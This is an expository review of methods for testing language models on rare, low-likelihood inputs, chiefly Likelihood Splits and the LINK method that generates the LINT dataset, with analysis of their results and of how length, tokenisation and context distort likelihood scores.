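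A relative increase in errors looks large when a model made few errors to begin with. ELECTRA-large's 93% increase on SNLI is a drop of 8.4 points. The figures for SPIDER and BoolQ are the highest among the four models tested on each, and ELECTRA-large's errors on BoolQ rose by only 20%. All the models did worse on the tail of every dataset, but on BoolQ the gap was sometimes only three points.

Length accounts for much of the drop in accuracy on SPIDER. With the fine-tuned GPT-2, controlling for length reduced T5-base's drop from 12.6 points to 7.3. With the prompted GPT-2, whose scores follow length more closely, it reduced the drop from 18.0 points to 5.1. When the researchers split SPIDER by length alone, T5-base's accuracy fell to 50.0%, lower than on any of the Likelihood Splits. On SNLI and BoolQ, most models did slightly worse with length controlled, so long sentences can't explain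 the difficulty there.

A drop in accuracy on SNLI could also mean that its tail contains many ambiguous or mislabelled pairs. To check, Godbole and Jia estimated human accuracy from the roughly 10% of examples that five annotators had labelled. It fell from 88.7% on the random splits to 83.6% on the Likelihood Split, or to 84.4% with length control, so some of the tail is evidently harder for people as well as models. The models lost more accuracy, though. With length control, human errors rose by 38%, while ELECTRA-large's more than doubled. All four fully trained models beat the human estimate on the random splits but fell below it on this tail.

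They may have lost more partly because shortcuts worked less well. The researchers trained one model on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, it should only have been able to guess among three labels, but it was right 70.2% of the time on random splits because certain words in SNLI's hypotheses predict the label. On the Likelihood Split, its accuracy fell to 64.6%. A model that relies on such clues will do worse on the tail even if it has no trouble with rare wording.

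### What the reversed split rules out

Any systematic difference between training and test data might lower accuracy, whether or not the test data are rare. Godbole and Jia checked this by reversing the split, training the models on the least likely examples and testing them on the most likely ones.

The drop disappeared when the splits were reversed. T5-base reached 83.9% on SPIDER, compared with 78.6% on a random split. ELECTRA-large reached 96.7% on SNLI, compared with 91.0% on a random split, and 85.8% on BoolQ, about the same as its 85.5% on random splits. A smaller version of ELECTRA scored one point below its random-split average on BoolQ, which is within the variation between random splits. Reversing the length-controlled splits gave similar results.

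The reversed split also has a mismatch in likelihood, so whether a mismatch lowers accuracy depends on its direction. Godbole and Jia conclude that the splits are difficult specifically because models have to generalise to the tail.

The conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Tail examples may be harder than head examples regardless of how a model was trained. This would also produce low accuracy on the ordinary split and high accuracy on the reversed one, and it would explain why accuracy on the reversed splits of SPIDER and SNLI was higher than on random ones. The fall in human accuracy fits this explanation too, since the annotators had not been trained on the head of SNLI.

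A further comparison could separate the two explanations. Researchers would train one model on head examples and another on a random sample of the same size, then test both on the same tail examples. If both did equally badly, the examples would be hard in themselves, but if the second model did better, the lack of tail examples in the first model's training would explain the difference. Neither the ordinary nor the reversed split provides this comparison.

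*Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) splits hate speech datasets by a model's internal representations of the texts instead of by likelihood. Models did badly on the hardest split, but on a separate random sample the same models did about as well as models trained on random data. They had therefore learned the task from the unusual training set, and their poor results were due to the test examples or their distance from the training set. Random samples could also be used to test models trained on a Likelihood Split, which would show whether training only on the head leaves a model worse at the task in general.

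### What was in the tail

Godbole and Jia compared the evaluation sets with the training sets to find out why some examples were in the tail, because GPT-2's likelihood is a single number and does not show the reason.

Rare words were one reason. The researchers counted a word as rare if it occurs at most once per million words in SUBTLEXus, a list of word frequencies in American English. They then measured the share of rare words in each development set and, for SPIDER, compared it with the share in 500 random splits. The Likelihood Splits had a larger share of rare words, and length control increased it further. The six invented questions follow this pattern, with a short question about herpetologists replacing a long one about singers.

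SPIDER's tail also contained harder programs, although GPT-2 had scored only the questions, not the SQL. The dataset comes with a tool that rates programs from "easy" to "extra hard". With a prompted GPT-2 and no length control, 25% of the development examples were extra hard and 8% were easy, compared with 16% and 23% in a random split. People evidently need more unusual questions to ask for more complicated things.

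On the development sets, T5-base scored 80.6% with the random split and 64.8% with the Likelihood Split. The Likelihood Split has a harder mix of programs, but that alone would have lowered the score only to about 77% if T5-base had kept its random-split accuracy at each level of difficulty. Even on easy programs, its accuracy fell from 92% to 81%.

They made the same calculation for new combinations of program parts. In the tail, 44% of programs contained a combination missing from the training set, compared with 26% in the random split. This difference would have reduced T5-base's score to about 76%. The two effects can't simply be added, because a hard program is more likely to contain a new combination. Each accounts for less than a third of the drop. Length probably accounts for much of the rest, because controlling for length made the biggest difference on this version of the split.

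SNLI's tail had longer sentences, more rare words, more complex syntax and a higher reading level than its training set. Controlling for length unexpectedly made the hypotheses in the evaluation set syntactically simpler than those in training, yet accuracy fell slightly. Complex syntax therefore can't be the main reason the length-controlled split is hard. The larger share of rare words explains some of the difficulty.

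Godbole and Jia also read through RoBERTa-large's mistakes on the length-controlled version. Several involved knowledge of the world:

- RoBERTa-large did not connect a performer jumping off the stage into a crowd with the word "crowdsurfing".
- It treated "A child is using lincoln logs" as contradicting a premise about a toy construction set, although Lincoln Logs are such a toy.
- It did not infer that riding a zip line is an exciting adventure.

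Other errors reflected flaws in the data more than in the model. In one pair, the premise mentions a crowd outdoors and the hypothesis says "There is a crown outdoors." The official label is entailment, because the annotator evidently meant "crowd", but RoBERTa-large answered "neutral". Another pair is labeled entailment even though its premise, that a young man is talking into a microphone, doesn't imply its hypothesis, that high winds will interfere with the recording. The researchers judged that only a small fraction of the errors came from ambiguous or wrong labels. Typing errors make a text less likely under any good language model, so a tail defined by likelihood will tend to include them.

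These examples blur Godbole and Jia's distinction between processing rare sentences, which they set out to test, and remembering rare facts. A model that has not learned what "crowdsurfing" means cannot process the sentence properly, and it learns such meanings from the same training text that supplies its facts. Likelihood Splits still require knowledge, but they require less factual recall than a closed-book question about a poet's birthplace because the input includes the premise, passage or database.

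Godbole and Jia acknowledge that the properties they studied do not fully explain why the splits are hard. They also cannot guarantee that a model can learn every skill the tail requires from the training set, or that a Likelihood Split of some other dataset would be much harder than a random one. They present the method as a supplement to other tests that takes little work. A Likelihood Split covers more skills at once than a split designed around one skill, such as handling longer sentences, but it is less useful for pinpointing a weakness.

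### Whether the scoring model is at a disadvantage

A test built with the help of a model can be biased against that model. In adversarial filtering, researchers remove the examples that a chosen model answers correctly. The remaining examples are the ones that model got wrong, so it tends to score worse on them than an equally good model.

Likelihood Splits might have had the same effect on GPT-2. Godbole and Jia checked by training GPT-2 to write SQL programs and comparing it with T5-base. On random splits of SPIDER, the medium-sized GPT-2 that supplied the scores was 9.3 points behind T5-base. The gap was 8.8 to 11.4 points on the four Likelihood Splits made with that model, and 8.7 to 10.1 points on three other difficult splits made without GPT-2.

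GPT-2 was therefore at little or no disadvantage, although the 11.4 on one length-controlled split is slightly outside the usual range. This makes sense because the score depends on how predictable a question is, not on whether GPT-2 can answer it. The test covered only one dataset and one family of scoring models. A larger GPT-2 produced nearly the same ranking of the questions as the medium-sized one.

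Godbole and Jia cite an earlier experiment in which adversarial filtering of SNLI lowered human accuracy from 88% to 78% on the hardest version. On their own likelihood-based splits, human accuracy fell by at most about five points, which suggests that splitting by likelihood selects fewer mislabelled and ambiguous examples than adversarial filtering does.

### Later tests that use likelihood

Few researchers have taken up the method directly, and there seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that divides a dataset into training and test sets by likelihood. One likely reason is that large models now often do a task from a prompt alone, so there is no training set to restrict to the head. Researchers can still sort the test inputs by likelihood and compare the groups.

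In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023) used Alpaca 7B, an open model of that year, and defined the atypicality of a prompt as its negative log-likelihood. They sorted the prompts into equal groups by atypicality and measured accuracy in each group on three classification tasks, including sorting news articles by topic. As atypicality rose, accuracy fell and calibration got worse. (A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.) But this definition adds up the log-likelihoods of all the tokens without correcting for length, so the atypical groups probably contained more long prompts.

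In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took datasets of true and false statements and made several altered versions of each. They added typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They then ordered the versions by average perplexity, which they used as a stand-in for how much a statement differs from the training text.

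They then measured how well the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while reading a statement, separated true statements from false ones. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, separately on each version, and also asked the models directly whether each statement was true. The score was the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the AUC on the simplest dataset started at 0.96 or above and fell as perplexity rose. The other models and datasets mostly showed the same decline, but its steepness varied widely, from almost flat for a small Gemma 3 model to steepest for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

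Translation was the exception, since it did not measurably raise perplexity but damaged the separation of true and false statements more than the other changes did. A test that defined the tail by perplexity alone would have put the translated statements in the head and missed the models' biggest weakness. The topics of MMLU, a broad exam for language models, did not follow the expected pattern either. US history questions had low perplexity, but the probe's accuracy on them fell sharply when the wording changed. Its accuracy fell less on electrical engineering questions, which had higher perplexity before the change. Haller and colleagues acknowledge that many of the altered sentences are unlike anything a user would normally type, so their results are evidence about damaged or oddly arranged text more than about naturally rare sentences.

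Researchers who build test sets of rare inputs now select by frequency more often than by likelihood. The closest counterpart to a Likelihood Split is in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025), which redivides WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers counted sequences of one to four tokens and moved the documents with the largest share of sequences that occur only once into the new validation and test sets. The procedure works like Godbole and Jia's but uses a count in place of s(x).

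*LongTail-Swap* (2025) also groups words by how often they occur in the training text, but uses likelihood to obtain the model's answer. A model passes an item if it gives a higher likelihood to a sensible sentence, such as one about a cat sleeping on a mat, than to the same sentence with "boat" in place of "cat". *Adam's Law* (2026) pairs high-frequency and low-frequency wordings of the same problem. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) selects words by frequency and only then checks the likelihood of the sentences.

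Any method that redivides a dataset can use only the examples already in it. If the annotators wrote no questions about herpetologists, the tail will contain none, whichever score is used. Godbole and Jia note that creating new data may then be the only option. *In Search of the Long-Tail* creates new data with a method called LINK, which generates statements and still sorts them by likelihood.

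## Generating true statements of low likelihood

The easiest way to get test statements that no dataset contains is to have a language model write them. This is harder if the statements also have to be rare, because the model tends to write likely statements, and many of the unlikely ones it writes are false.

### Why models seldom write unlikely statements

A language model writes by sampling one token at a time according to the probabilities it assigns, so a statement with a probability of one in a million comes up about once in a million attempts. People may not be much better at producing unlikely statements. *In Search of the Long-Tail* cites research from the 1970s in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind.

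Training a raw language model to be an assistant makes its answers even more predictable. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of the calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%.

They also followed this narrowing through the training of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released a version from every stage. At each stage, they told the model how often to give each answer, then measured the mismatch between this target and its actual answer frequencies as the share of probability that would have to move for the two to agree. The average mismatch was 0.24 for the raw model and 0.44 after the last stage.

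Models may still have information about the less common answers. Jang and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how Americans had responded to 100 survey questions. When it answered each question in the role of 100 different people, the distribution of its answers was 0.46 away from the real one by the same measure. When it described the whole distribution in one response, the distance was 0.22.

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) traces part of the narrowing to the people who rate answers during training, because they tend to prefer familiar text. It proposes a prompt that asks for five answers and a probability for each. VentureBeat reported that stories by Gemini 2.5 Flash became steadily more varied as the researchers lowered the probability threshold in the prompt from 1 to 0.001. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as, or worse than, asking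 for all possible answers. Both studies measured variety, which differs from low likelihood because a varied list, such as one of fifty famous dishes, may contain nothing rare.

The second problem is that a statement can have a low likelihood because it is rare or because it is false. "Bananas are purple" scored below "Bananas are yellow" in the earlier example because it is false, but a true statement about an obscure fruit might get the same score. The least likely statements a model produces will therefore include many of its mistakes.

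### LINK on a food-allergy rule

LINK, short for Logic-Induced-Knowledge-Search, avoids asking a model for a whole statement. It starts from a rule with blanks and fills one blank at a time, and it checks and ranks the candidates before going on. One of its rules concerns food allergies:

allergic_to(Person X, Allergen A) & one_type_of(Ingredient Z, Allergen A) & ingredient_in(Ingredient Z, Dish B) → cannot_eat(Person X, Dish B)

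Under this rule, a person who is allergic to A cannot eat B if Z is a type of A and an ingredient in B. If the rule is sound, any values that meet its conditions also make the conclusion true, so LINK only has to check simple facts, such as whether a dish contains butter.

The researchers wrote 417 such rules with GPT-4's help. Each needs at least three variables that form a chain, and the conclusion must not merely reword the premise. They also excluded facts that a model is unlikely to know, such as the exact height of a tree.

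For the allergy rule, the search goes as follows.

1. **Choose the order.** The chain runs from Person X to allergen A, ingredient Z and dish B. Person X remains a placeholder, so the search begins with the allergen.
2. **Propose values.** Suppose the search has already chosen dairy and butter. LINK prompts InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, for 50 dishes that complete "ingredient_in(butter, B)". It makes up to four such requests and stops early if two in a row produce nothing correct.
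3. **Check them.** A second model, Flan-T5-XXL, acts as the critic. For the candidate "saag chicken", it judges whether this is a dish and whether butter is an ingredient in it. LINK uses the probability of the answer "yes", and rejects the candidate if it is too low.
4. **Rank them.** A third model, LLaMA-7B, computes the likelihood of the facts chosen so far, written as sentences and joined with "and". LINK sorts the candidates from lowest to highest likelihood and keeps the first 75%, or the first 200 if there are more than 200. To produce head statements, it sorts from highest to lowest instead.
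5. **Go on to the next variable**, and repeat the last three steps until none is left.

LINK adjusts the critic's cutoff because Flan-T5-XXL often gave true facts a low probability, although it still ranked them above false ones. The cutoff starts at 0.85 and drops in steps of 0.05 until some values pass. If a later value scores much higher, LINK raises the cutoff again and discards earlier values that no longer meet it.

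The finished statement includes only the parts of the rule that mention Person X: "If Person X is allergic to dairy, Person X cannot eat saag chicken." It omits butter, so a model judging the statement must infer how the dish and the allergen are connected.

LINT, the dataset built this way, has 54,220 head statements and 54,366 tail statements across four domains: temporal, locational, natural properties, and capability and advice.

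### Measuring the distance between head and tail

To find out whether the tail statements really were less likely, the researchers computed a separation score for each rule:

δ = mean log-likelihood of the head statements − mean log-likelihood of the tail statements

If a rule's head statements have an average log-likelihood of −40 and its tail statements −42, δ is 2. A value near zero means the two groups are about equally likely, and a negative value means the supposed tail statements are more likely. The researchers regarded anything above 0.3 as a decent separation. They used InstructGPT to compute these log-likelihoods and a different model to rank the candidates.

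For comparison, ChatGPT and GPT-4 received the same rules in plain English and filled in all the blanks in a rule at once, producing 50 sets of values at a time. For the tail statements, the prompt also included the instruction "Use less frequent terms of A and B and C." Each model produced 200 head and 200 tail statements per rule. Averaged over 200 rules, δ was 0.48 for LINK, −0.14 for ChatGPT and −0.02 for GPT-4.

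The instruction to use rarer terms had almost no effect on the average likelihood of GPT-4's statements, and ChatGPT's "tail" statements were slightly more likely than its head statements. The researchers tried ten wordings with GPT-4, using some to ask for less common words or entities and one to ask explicitly for terms with a "lower probability in language model distribution". None of the wordings consistently brought GPT-4's results closer to LINK's.

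The experiment doesn't show that the models could not produce rarer terms, because nobody counted how often the terms occur in a corpus. GPT-4 may not have followed the instruction, or it may have followed it and used rarer names without making the whole statements less likely. For instance, English texts seldom mention the Indonesian dish gado-gado, but its name is fairly predictable in a sentence about peanut allergy because the dish comes with peanut sauce.

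For the same reason, 0.48 is not evidence that LINK's terms are infrequent. The researchers intended to fill the rules with words that are less likely to appear in a training corpus, but they used likelihood for both selection and evaluation. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had to produce low-likelihood statements without seeing any scores. The comparison shows that LINK's selection works and carries over from LLaMA-7B to InstructGPT, and that an instruction is a poor substitute for it. Using one model's scores to define the tail for other models also assumes that they assign low likelihood to the same statements.

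### The reranker and the critic

The ranking step separates the head statements from the tail statements. When the researchers replaced it with a random choice of candidates, the two groups became inseparable. Using GPT-4 instead of InstructGPT to propose values made little difference to the likelihoods or to the share of correct statements. Temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks its less probable tokens, also made little difference, although the lowest of three settings failed to produce a separate tail for one of six rules.

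The researchers also tested whether they could skip the step-by-step search and sort GPT-4's finished statements instead. They ranked the statements with InstructGPT and kept the least likely 75% of the tail list and the most likely 75% of the head list. This barely changed the overlap, so they concluded that the selection has to happen during the search.

The test was mild, though. If two lists span the same range of likelihoods, and one loses its most likely quarter and the other its least likely quarter, about two thirds of what remains in each still falls in the range they share. LINK applies its cut after every variable, so the effect can build up. A stricter cut on the finished statements might have separated the lists further, but it would have discarded most of the statements. It also could not have produced any statement less likely than those GPT-4 had already written.

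Removing the critic reduced accuracy far more in the tail than in the head. For a few sampled rules, human annotators judged the following percentages of statements correct, meaning that the facts were right and each value was of the right type.

| Version of LINK | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 93.0 | 91.3 |
| Without the critic | 59.8 | 33.0 |
| Without the critic or the reranker | 59.3 | 58.3 |

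The last two rows show how strongly low likelihood selects for errors. Without a critic or a reranker, nearly three in five statements were correct. Reranking towards low likelihood without a critic cut this to one in three, while reranking towards high likelihood left it about the same. When GPT-4 proposed the values, reranking towards low likelihood without a critic reduced the share of correct statements from 74.5% to 40.0%, so the statements still needed checking even with a better source of facts.

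### How many of the statements are true

For a broader check, crowd workers judged 4,000 statements from LINT, about half of them from the tail. Three workers judged each statement, and the majority decided.

| Source | Right types (%) | Right facts (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.4 | 67.5 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4 | 91.8 | 84.8 | 78.2 |
| LINK | 94.2 | 88.7 | 84.0 |

LINK was more accurate than GPT-4, and its statements had lower likelihood. But about one in six of them was faulty, so anyone using LINT needs the human labels or another check. The share of correct tail statements ranged from 94% for natural properties to 71% for the locational domain.

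Some faults were plain errors, such as a statement that someone in Houston cannot eat chocolate because the city forbids it. Others came from missing detail. Annotators rejected LINK's statement that a person with hepatitis should take sofosbuvir, because doctors use the drug mainly for hepatitis C. A few statements had a value of the wrong type but a sound conclusion. One said correctly that a car would not fit in a drawer that has trouble containing a scroll saw, but the rule required a tool, and a car is not a tool.

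### GPT-4 on head and tail statements

The researchers then tested InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, models from 2022 and 2023, on 1,925 head statements and 1,856 tail statements that the crowd workers had labelled. The models had to decide whether each premise implied its conclusion. Statements the workers marked as factually wrong served as negative examples.

Each statement became 13 questions, which asked whether it was true, whether it was right or wrong, or whether its premise contradicted its conclusion. About half negated the conclusion or reversed the question in another way, so that the correct answer changed from "yes" to "no".

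In the final version of *In Search of the Long-Tail*, a model gets credit for a statement only if it answers all 13 questions correctly. By this rule, GPT-4's score fell from 23.64% on the head to 18.66% on the tail, which the abstract reports as a relative drop of 21%. An earlier version used average accuracy over the 13 questions as its main score and reported drops of up to 5%. By that measure, when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning first, its score dropped by 1.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the domain.

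The change from 5% to 21% makes GPT-4 sound four times as weak on the tail as before. The table compares the two ways of scoring, and its last three columns are calculated from the head and tail scores.

| Scoring | Head (%) | Tail (%) | Drop in points | Relative drop in accuracy | Relative rise in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 correct | 23.64 | 18.66 | 5.0 | 21% | 7% |
| Average, temporal | 83.14 | 78.97 | 4.2 | 5% | 25% |
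| Average, natural properties | 67.07 | 63.40 | 3.7 | 5% | 11% |
| Average, capability and advice | 81.79 | 80.19 | 1.6 | 2% | 9% |
| Average, locational | 68.90 | 67.07 | 1.8 | 3% | 6% |

In points, the drop under the strict rule is only slightly larger than the largest drop in the averages. The relative drop is much larger because GPT-4's score under the strict rule was already low. Reporting the relative rise in errors, as Godbole and Jia did for their Likelihood Splits, would have made the tail look easier under the strict rule than under the average in three of the four domains.

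A strict rule can also turn a small change on single questions into a large relative one. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time on the head and 88% on the tail, and its mistakes are independent. It gets all 13 right for 25% of the head statements (0.9¹³) and 19% of the tail statements (0.88¹³), so a two-point drop in accuracy on single questions becomes a relative drop of 25% under the strict rule.

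GPT-4's mistakes evidently clustered on particular statements. Its average accuracy was around 75%, so if its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 13 answers right on only about 2% of the statements. It did so on 24%. This clustering weakens the magnifying effect but does not remove it.

The drop is probably real. A gap of five points is nearly four times the standard error if the statements are independent. However, statements from the same rule resemble each other, so the true uncertainty is larger.

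### What the strict rule adds

The strict rule is justified because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero under it. The average rewards a model that leans towards one answer, since always saying "no" is correct on about half of the questions. InstructGPT almost always said "no" when it answered without reasoning first. On head statements about natural properties, it was right on 94% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 3% of those whose answer was "yes". Its average was 52%, although it had hardly judged the statements at all.

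GPT-4 showed the same tendency less strongly, with 89% and 31% on the same statements. The researchers suspect that training with human feedback had made the models less likely to draw definite conclusions. One premise gave a person's age as 17 years and 8 months, and GPT-4 had to judge whether this person could not consume bourbon. It answered "no" on the grounds that the legal drinking age is 18 or 21 in many countries and the person's country was not specified.

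This lean sometimes differed between head and tail. On locational statements, InstructGPT's accuracy on positive questions rose from 23% on the head to 41% on the tail, while its accuracy on negative questions fell from 88% to 76%. The researchers describe a rise on positive questions for all models and most domains, but their figures for GPT-4 without reasoning show a rise only in the locational domain. A shift towards "yes" can raise or lower a score even if a model knows the head and tail facts equally well.

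The strict score therefore measures both knowledge of a fact and consistency across wordings. Badhe and colleagues note that prompt wording affects accuracy most when the knowledge is rare. If that was true of GPT-4, part of the drop from 23.64% to 18.66% may reflect less consistent answers about facts it partly knew.

Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Calderon and colleagues, who also required a correct answer to every question about a fact, compared two phrasings of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect. But their rewordings were less drastic than LINT's, and none negated the fact.

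### The human comparison

Seventeen crowd workers who had not labelled the data judged the same statements. In three of the domains, their accuracy was between 82% and 85% and changed by at most 1.5 points from head to tail. In the locational domain, it fell from 75.7% to 67.4%. These percentages match 53 correct answers out of 70 and 60 out of 89, so the locational samples were probably very small and the fall could easily be due to chance. Chance could also explain the changes in GPT-4's locational scores, which rose by two points when it answered without reasoning and fell by two when it reasoned first.

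The researchers told the workers to use search engines, so the stable human scores are weak evidence that the tail statements are no harder in themselves. A person who looks up an obscure dish finds its ingredients about as easily as those of a well-known one, whereas the models had to rely on what they had stored. A fairer comparison would have given the models a search tool or kept the people from using one.

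The workers also judged each statement in only one format, so their accuracy is comparable with GPT-4's averages but not with its strict scores. The widest gap on the tail was 19 points, for natural properties, where the workers scored 82% and GPT-4 63%. The gap for these statements was already 15 points on the head. On temporal statements, GPT-4 was within two points of the workers on the head and about four on the tail. Much higher scores may not have been possible, because the people who labelled the data often disagreed about the facts.

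### Missing knowledge as an explanation

LINT is meant to test reasoning, but the researchers acknowledge that models may lack some of the knowledge in the tail. In one of their examples, a bag has trouble containing a pandeiro, so a dhak cannot fit in it. The inference is trivial for anyone who knows that a pandeiro is a Brazilian hand drum like a tambourine and that a dhak is a large barrel drum from Bengal. GPT-4 replied that the size of one does not directly relate to the size of the other. The human worker also got it wrong, even with a search engine available.

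LINK leaves the intermediate facts out of the finished statements, so missing knowledge can cause errors under any rule. For example, a model that does not know saag chicken contains butter cannot connect the dish with a dairy allergy, even if it reasons well.

Some evidence suggests this isn't the whole explanation. The researchers avoided rules that require facts a model couldn't be expected to have, and InstructGPT had proposed the values. GPT-4 is a stronger model, so it probably had many of the same facts. But InstructGPT only had to include saag chicken in a list of dishes made with butter. A model taking the test has to start from the dish and find the ingredient, and models often fail to recall a fact in the opposite direction.

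Even a recent model that has stored nearly all the facts could do worse on LINT's tail, because such models recall unpopular facts less reliably than popular ones. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before answering narrowed this gap from about 21 to 12.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

A direct test would first ask a model about each intermediate fact, such as whether saag chicken contains butter, and then compare its scores on head and tail statements, using only those whose facts it got right. These questions would be easy to write because LINK has to find the facts anyway. Any remaining drop from head to tail would be better evidence of weak reasoning than the present scores.

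No one seems to have published a run of LINT on a model from 2025 or 2026, so its results describe models that are now several generations old. Huihan Li, first author on the LINK paper, has since worked with counts instead of likelihoods. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues used OLMo 2 because its open training corpus let them look up how often tokens occur in it. *CoLoTa* (2025), a later commonsense reasoning dataset, also builds its questions around long-tail knowledge about particular entities.

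## What a low likelihood score reflects besides rarity

Godbole and Jia's splits and LINK both use a language model's likelihood as a stand-in for how rare a text is. But a text can also score low because it is long or contains a typo or a false claim. The score also depends on how the model divides words into tokens, on the text that comes before, and on which model scores it.

### Length and averages

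Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log-likelihood over the tokens. It is the exponential of the negative of this average, so a lower average means a higher perplexity.

Godbole and Jia rejected perplexity because it pushed short examples into the tail. Three sentences that LeBrun and colleagues generated with a GPT-2 model show how this can happen. The log-likelihoods are theirs, and the values in the last two columns are per word rather than per token.

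| Sentence | Words | Log-likelihood | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So what's going to happen? | 5 | −17.4 | −3.5 | 33 |
| "We're very excited to have the opportunity to help them," he says. | 12 | −29.4 | −2.4 | 12 |
| To me, the fisheries are in the midst of a global financial crisis. | 13 | −41.5 | −3.2 | 24 |

By log-likelihood, the odd sentence about fisheries is the furthest into the tail and the five-word question is the closest to the head. By perplexity, the question is the furthest into the tail, although it is surely the most ordinary of the three. This is probably because the first words of a text are hard to predict, since the model has little context, and they raise perplexity more in a short text, where the average covers fewer tokens. A single unusual word also has a larger effect in a short text for the same reason.

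Sorting examples into buckets by length avoids both problems, but the scores then no longer show whether a given five-word question is rarer than a given twelve-word one.

### How the model divides words

The average log-probability per token also depends on the tokeniser, the program that divides a text into tokens. Suppose a model scores two names after "The company opened an office in". "Chile" is a single token with a log-probability of −7. The tokeniser splits "Tarapaca" into "Tara" and "paca". "Tara" has a log-probability of −9, and "paca" has −0.5 because little else follows "Tara" in this position. "Tarapaca" therefore has a higher average than "Chile", −4.75 against −7, although its total of −9.5 is lower.

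In total, Tarapaca scores −9.5 and Chile −7, so Tarapaca is less likely. Averaged per token, Tarapaca scores −4.75 and Chile still scores −7, so Tarapaca looks more likely. This happens because Tarapaca's second token is easy to predict, which raises the average despite the difficult first token. It would not happen if the tokeniser kept "Tarapaca" whole, or if we divided the total by the number of words instead.

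Models such as BERT predict a hidden word from the text on both sides. The original way to score a sentence with them is to hide one token at a time and add up the log-probabilities. This scores words with several tokens too high, because the rest of the word stays visible. When "Tara" is hidden in "Tarapaca", for example, "paca" makes it easy to predict. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) used a corrected method that also hides the later tokens of the same word.

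### The text that comes before

The same sentence can be likely in one context and unlikely in another. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers put a single word in front of "I wanted to become a...". BERT gave words like "pilot" a higher probability when the word in front was "airplane" than when it was an unrelated word such as "table".

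Anyone who scores a dataset has to choose a context, even an empty one. Godbole and Jia included the correct label in GPT-2's prompt for SNLI but not for BoolQ. They chose the prompts that seemed most natural before they knew how the choice affected accuracy, so they did not select the wording to produce the largest drop. Other reasonable prompts would still have put different examples in the tail.

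Which examples fall in the tail depends on whether the language model that scores them is prompted or fine-tuned, and neither method consistently finds the harder tail. On SPIDER, the tail chosen by a prompted GPT-2 was harder for T5-base than the one chosen by a fine-tuned GPT-2. On SNLI, the fine-tuned GPT-2 chose the harder tail, and ELECTRA-large scored 82.6% on it, compared with 85.9% on the tail chosen by the prompted GPT-2.

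### A language with known probabilities

Length, tokens and context affect what a score measures, and the model's probabilities may also be wrong. Nobody can check this directly for English, because the true probability of an English sentence is unknown. LeBrun and colleagues therefore made artificial languages in which they could compute the true probability of each sentence.

1. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences from OpenWebText and treated its output as the language. The true probability of a sentence is then the probability that this model generates it.
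2. They generated a million sentences and trained new models on them. Some were also GPT-2 models, and one was an LSTM, an older type of network.
3. They generated another 500,000 sentences and compared each new model's log-likelihoods with the true ones.

The error for a sentence x is

error(x) = log P(x) under the new model − log P(x) in the language

An error of zero means that the new model gives the sentence its true probability, and an error of −3 means that it gives the sentence about a twentieth of that.

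The new models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the errors were larger for rarer sentences. A medium-sized GPT-2 did only slightly better than a small one. As the training data grew from one million to 30 million sentences, the errors shrank at first and then levelled off.

Rare sentences are often long, so small errors on each token might have added up. To check, LeBrun and colleagues multiplied the average error per token by the number of tokens. The errors on longer sentences were larger than this estimate, so averaging per token would not fully correct the errors.

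The models did much better on sentences they had trained on. After about five passes through the training set, a medium-sized GPT-2 gave nearly the right probability to all of its training sentences, common or rare, but still underestimated the probability of test sentences. A model will therefore tend to give a sentence it has trained on repeatedly a higher score than an equally rare sentence it hasn't. If a public dataset is in a scoring model's training text, part of the dataset's "head" may be examples the model has already processed.

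Since probabilities have to add up to one, the models must also have given some texts too much probability. LeBrun and colleagues did not find the excess among common sentences, so they looked at damaged ones. They applied up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. A GPT-2 model's estimates were about right after a few changes but too high after more, and they were also too high for strings of randomly chosen tokens. The models thus underestimated the probability of rare but well-formed sentences and overestimated that of gibberish.

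LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial language generated by GPT-2 is probably less structured than English. But they expected real languages to be harder to learn, partly because most of the models they tested had the same design as the one that generated the language. The errors were also larger for artificial languages in which the next word was more predictable. The experiment shows that a model can fit its training data well and still distort the tail. It doesn't show how much a recent model does so, because the models tested were tiny by current standards and even 30 million sentences is very little training text.

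### What the errors do to a ranking

A tail defined by likelihood depends only on the order of the scores, so errors that preserve the order don't change it. The table shows four texts with invented log-likelihoods and three kinds of error. The tail is the two texts with the lowest scores, shown in bold.

| Text | True value | Equal errors | Errors that grow with rarity | Uneven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
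| Common sentence | −30 | −33 | −33 | −33 |
| Rare sentence | −50 | −53 | −55 | **−59** |
| Rarer sentence | **−54** | **−57** | **−59** | **−58** |
| Scrambled text | **−60** | **−63** | **−66** | −56 |

If a model underestimates the likelihood of every text by the same amount, the texts keep the same order when ranked by likelihood. They also keep it if the underestimation grows steadily with rarity, as it did on average for well-formed sentences in LeBrun and colleagues' experiment. The underestimation in that experiment is therefore a smaller problem for a Likelihood Split than it may seem.

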